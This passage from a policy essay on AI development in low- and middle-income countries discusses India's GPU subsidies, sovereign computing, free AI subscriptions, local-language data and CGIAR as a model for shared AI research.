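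The government nevertheless plans to add 10,000 GPUs in the latest round of bidding. It would pay for five years of their time in advance and allocate it as people apply. If it buys every hour, it will have 438 million hours, 47 times what the 237 projects had received by August. At 115 rupees an hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half of the Mission's budget. The contracts at least have an end date, unlike India's fertiliser subsidy, but taxpayers rather than suppliers will bear the loss if nobody wants the chips in 2030.

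Sahdev objects that computing was going to get cheaper anyway, because large companies compete to lower its price. A chip bought today will be out of date in a few years. He argues that data in India's languages won't appear without public money, yet computing takes more than 40 percent of the budget. He is right about prices over the long run, though the shortages of October 2026 show that chips can be hard to get for a while. Some data projects also need chips to turn recordings into a working model.

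India has found one way to recover some of the money. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government will receive 1–2% of Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, in return for subsidised computing. At the company's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Few of the other projects are likely to repay anything.

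### The case for national computing capacity

Countries have good reasons to want computing of their own. The American order of June 2026 showed that a foreign government can cut off a rented model overnight. A health ministry may not want to send patients' records abroad, and engineers learn to adapt models by having chips to practise on. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and urges countries in the Global South to keep building infrastructure they control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries hosting data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it reflects, although its subject is competition between democracies and authoritarian powers.

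A national data centre gives a country less independence than its supporters may hope, because the chips come from abroad. GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI* describes how Kazakhstan's supercomputer had to wait for an American export licence, and how Malaysia announced "sovereign AI infrastructure" with Chinese chips and then retracted the statement under pressure. Some of the enthusiasm for national data centres comes from chip sellers. The World Bank quotes the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as saying "every country needs sovereign AI".

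Data centres are not an easy export business for countries with cheap electricity either. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled the trade in computing among 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at a world price, so the cost of producing computing differs by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Buyers who worry about unstable rules or the safety of their data will pay that much more to buy elsewhere. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is the credibility of a country's institutions.

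The argument for a small reserve is much stronger. Chips already in the country will keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws, and so will a downloaded open-weight model. Eight Nvidia H100s have enough memory for a compressed model with a trillion parameters. Suppliers in India have bid 140 rupees an hour per chip, so eight would cost about 10 million rupees a year, or roughly $100,000. Other countries would pay more, and a busy national service would need many such servers. But a government could still keep its most important medical and farm services running through a cut-off for a tiny fraction of what an AI industry costs.

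Neighbouring countries can also share computers. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing gives computing time to researchers across southern Africa, which keeps the machines busier than each country's own researchers could. India's unused computing hours suggest that keeping machines busy matters as much as the price of the chips.

### Free subscriptions and complete packages

AI companies have begun to supply some of the missing inputs themselves. In late 2025 OpenAI gave people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans, and Google offered customers of the mobile operator Jio 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan. A student who already has a phone and cheap data gets a more capable tutor at no cost.

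The offers do much less for people who are not yet using AI. ChatGPT already had a free version when hardly anyone in low-income countries was using it, so the subscription price was not what kept most people away. They may have needed better support for their language, a faster connection or a reason to try it. The World Bank also warns that a company offering free access can collect users' data, make it hard to leave and charge them later. A school that builds its lessons around a free plan should know what it will do when the offer ends.

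The United States government is promoting a much larger bundle. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme in which groups of American companies offer chips, data centres, models, security and applications abroad as a complete package. Government agencies can help buyers with loans and guarantees. Like India's package districts, the programme is attractive because nobody has to wait for a missing part.

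The package also ties every part to one country. If Washington cuts off a model or spare chips, a ministry that bought the whole package may have no substitute. The package fits local needs only if the sellers adapt it, and a buyer that borrows to pay for it stays in debt even if nobody uses the system. But *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes growing offers from China, India and the Gulf states, so a government can ask rival bidders for better terms.

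Those terms could include a trial on local patients or pupils before full payment, and the right to switch to another model. Chia and Ohlenburg estimate in *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* that governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about $5.4 trillion a year on purchases of all kinds, or 13 percent of GDP. AI is only a small part of this so far, but better contracts would cost little and improve what companies offer.

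### Data in local languages

Most African languages have less than ten hours of recorded speech that is clearly licensed for developers to use, according to the World Bank. That is far too little for a system that has to understand different accents over a noisy phone line. Masakhane, a network of hundreds of African researchers, has produced data sets in dozens of languages, and start-ups can build on them. But volunteers run most such projects on small grants that may not be renewed.

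Recording small languages is a good use of public money. A company that pays for recordings can't easily stop its rivals from benefiting, so companies will record too little. Unlike a chip, a recording of spoken Twi doesn't wear out, and many developers can use it at once. The work doesn't create a lasting need for subsidy, because the data remain useful after the grant ends, though languages change and somebody has to correct mistakes.

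Governments can add records they already hold, such as court rulings and health statistics, once they have removed personal details and put the records in a form software can read. India has done some of this with its court records.

Large foreign companies can also use openly shared data. This mostly benefits a Hausa speaker, since the next frontier model will handle her language better. But Brookings reports that Māori groups in New Zealand refused to join projects on neglected languages because they did not trust technology companies with the commercial use of their knowledge, and that these groups are writing their own rules for its use. Such communities should be able to share data under a licence, or not at all, even if models then work less well for them.

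### Could crop research centres be a model for AI?

IRRI and CIMMYT, the rice and wheat institutes, belong to CGIAR, a network of 13 international research centres. By 1970 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations could no longer fund the growing number of centres on their own. The World Bank and two United Nations agencies therefore brought governments and foundations together in 1971 to share the cost. Early donors mostly let the centres decide how to spend the money, which suited research that might take ten years. Later donors tied more of their funding to particular projects.

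The centres sent promising lines to national breeding programmes around the world, which planted them, reported the results and released whatever did well locally. National breeders also crossed the lines with their own. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 new varieties of 11 crops between 1960 and 2000, about 35 percent of which came directly from crosses made at the international centres. CGIAR estimates that its work has been worth $47 billion a year since the 1960s. CGIAR has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even a tenth of that would be an excellent return.

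An AI counterpart could produce what several countries need and companies neglect: speech recordings, small models for basic phones, and test questions with answers that local doctors or agronomists have checked. The tests may be the most valuable, because a ministry can reuse them on each new model. National teams would try the tools in their own clinics and fields and report what went wrong, as national breeders did. The AI centre should probably not try to build frontier models, which would cost far more than any crop centre and be out of date within months.

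Two existing proposals concentrate on computing, which is the easiest of the missing complements to rent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests that countries pool public computing and that development banks help poorer ones pay for access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which many countries would share the cost of a large computing project. Licensed organisations could then adapt the project's AI model for their own countries, much as national breeders adapted rice.

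*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to the testing role by proposing an African institute that would assess risks, test solutions and train officials. At the time, Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Caribou describes a coalition, the Alliance for Inclusive AI, that aims to reach 100 million people and raise $100 million by 2030. That is one dollar per person, which could pay for software and some training, but not for phones, credit or medicines.

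CGIAR's own AI programme, the CGIAR AI Hub in Abu Dhabi, turns its centres' research into software. The hub began as a partnership between the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation. Its main product is AgriLLM, a language model for farm advice, and a basic version came out in December 2025. In 2026 the hub was still developing a tool to help breeders search more than 700,000 seed and plant samples in CGIAR's 11 gene banks, and its tools for livestock and farm policy were only concepts.

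The Hub is trying to adapt AI as well as supply it. CGIAR held two workshops in June 2025, with about a hundred participants in total, to collect questions and answers for AgriLLM. The participants came from CGIAR's own research centres and tried to reflect the concerns of farmers, advisers and officials. Scientists can check whether an answer is correct, but farmers know better which questions they ask and which remedies they can afford. CGIAR planned further evaluations of AgriLLM after its launch, and these should include farmers' harvests and incomes.

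CGIAR's *AI for food systems transformation* reports uneven adoption of AI across the organisation's own centres and attributes it more to missing incentives and old ways of working than to technical problems. CGIAR has excellent data and well-trained staff but still lacks some of AI's complements, so a district clinic should expect to need help for longer than a typical pilot project lasts.

CGIAR still depends on grants after more than fifty years, because research that everyone can use for free has no paying customers to replace its donors. Donors who want an AI version of CGIAR should therefore expect to fund it for decades, and should decide in advance what results would lead them to stop. Fertiliser and GPU subsidies, by contrast, should have an end date, because users can eventually pay for what they find worthwhile.
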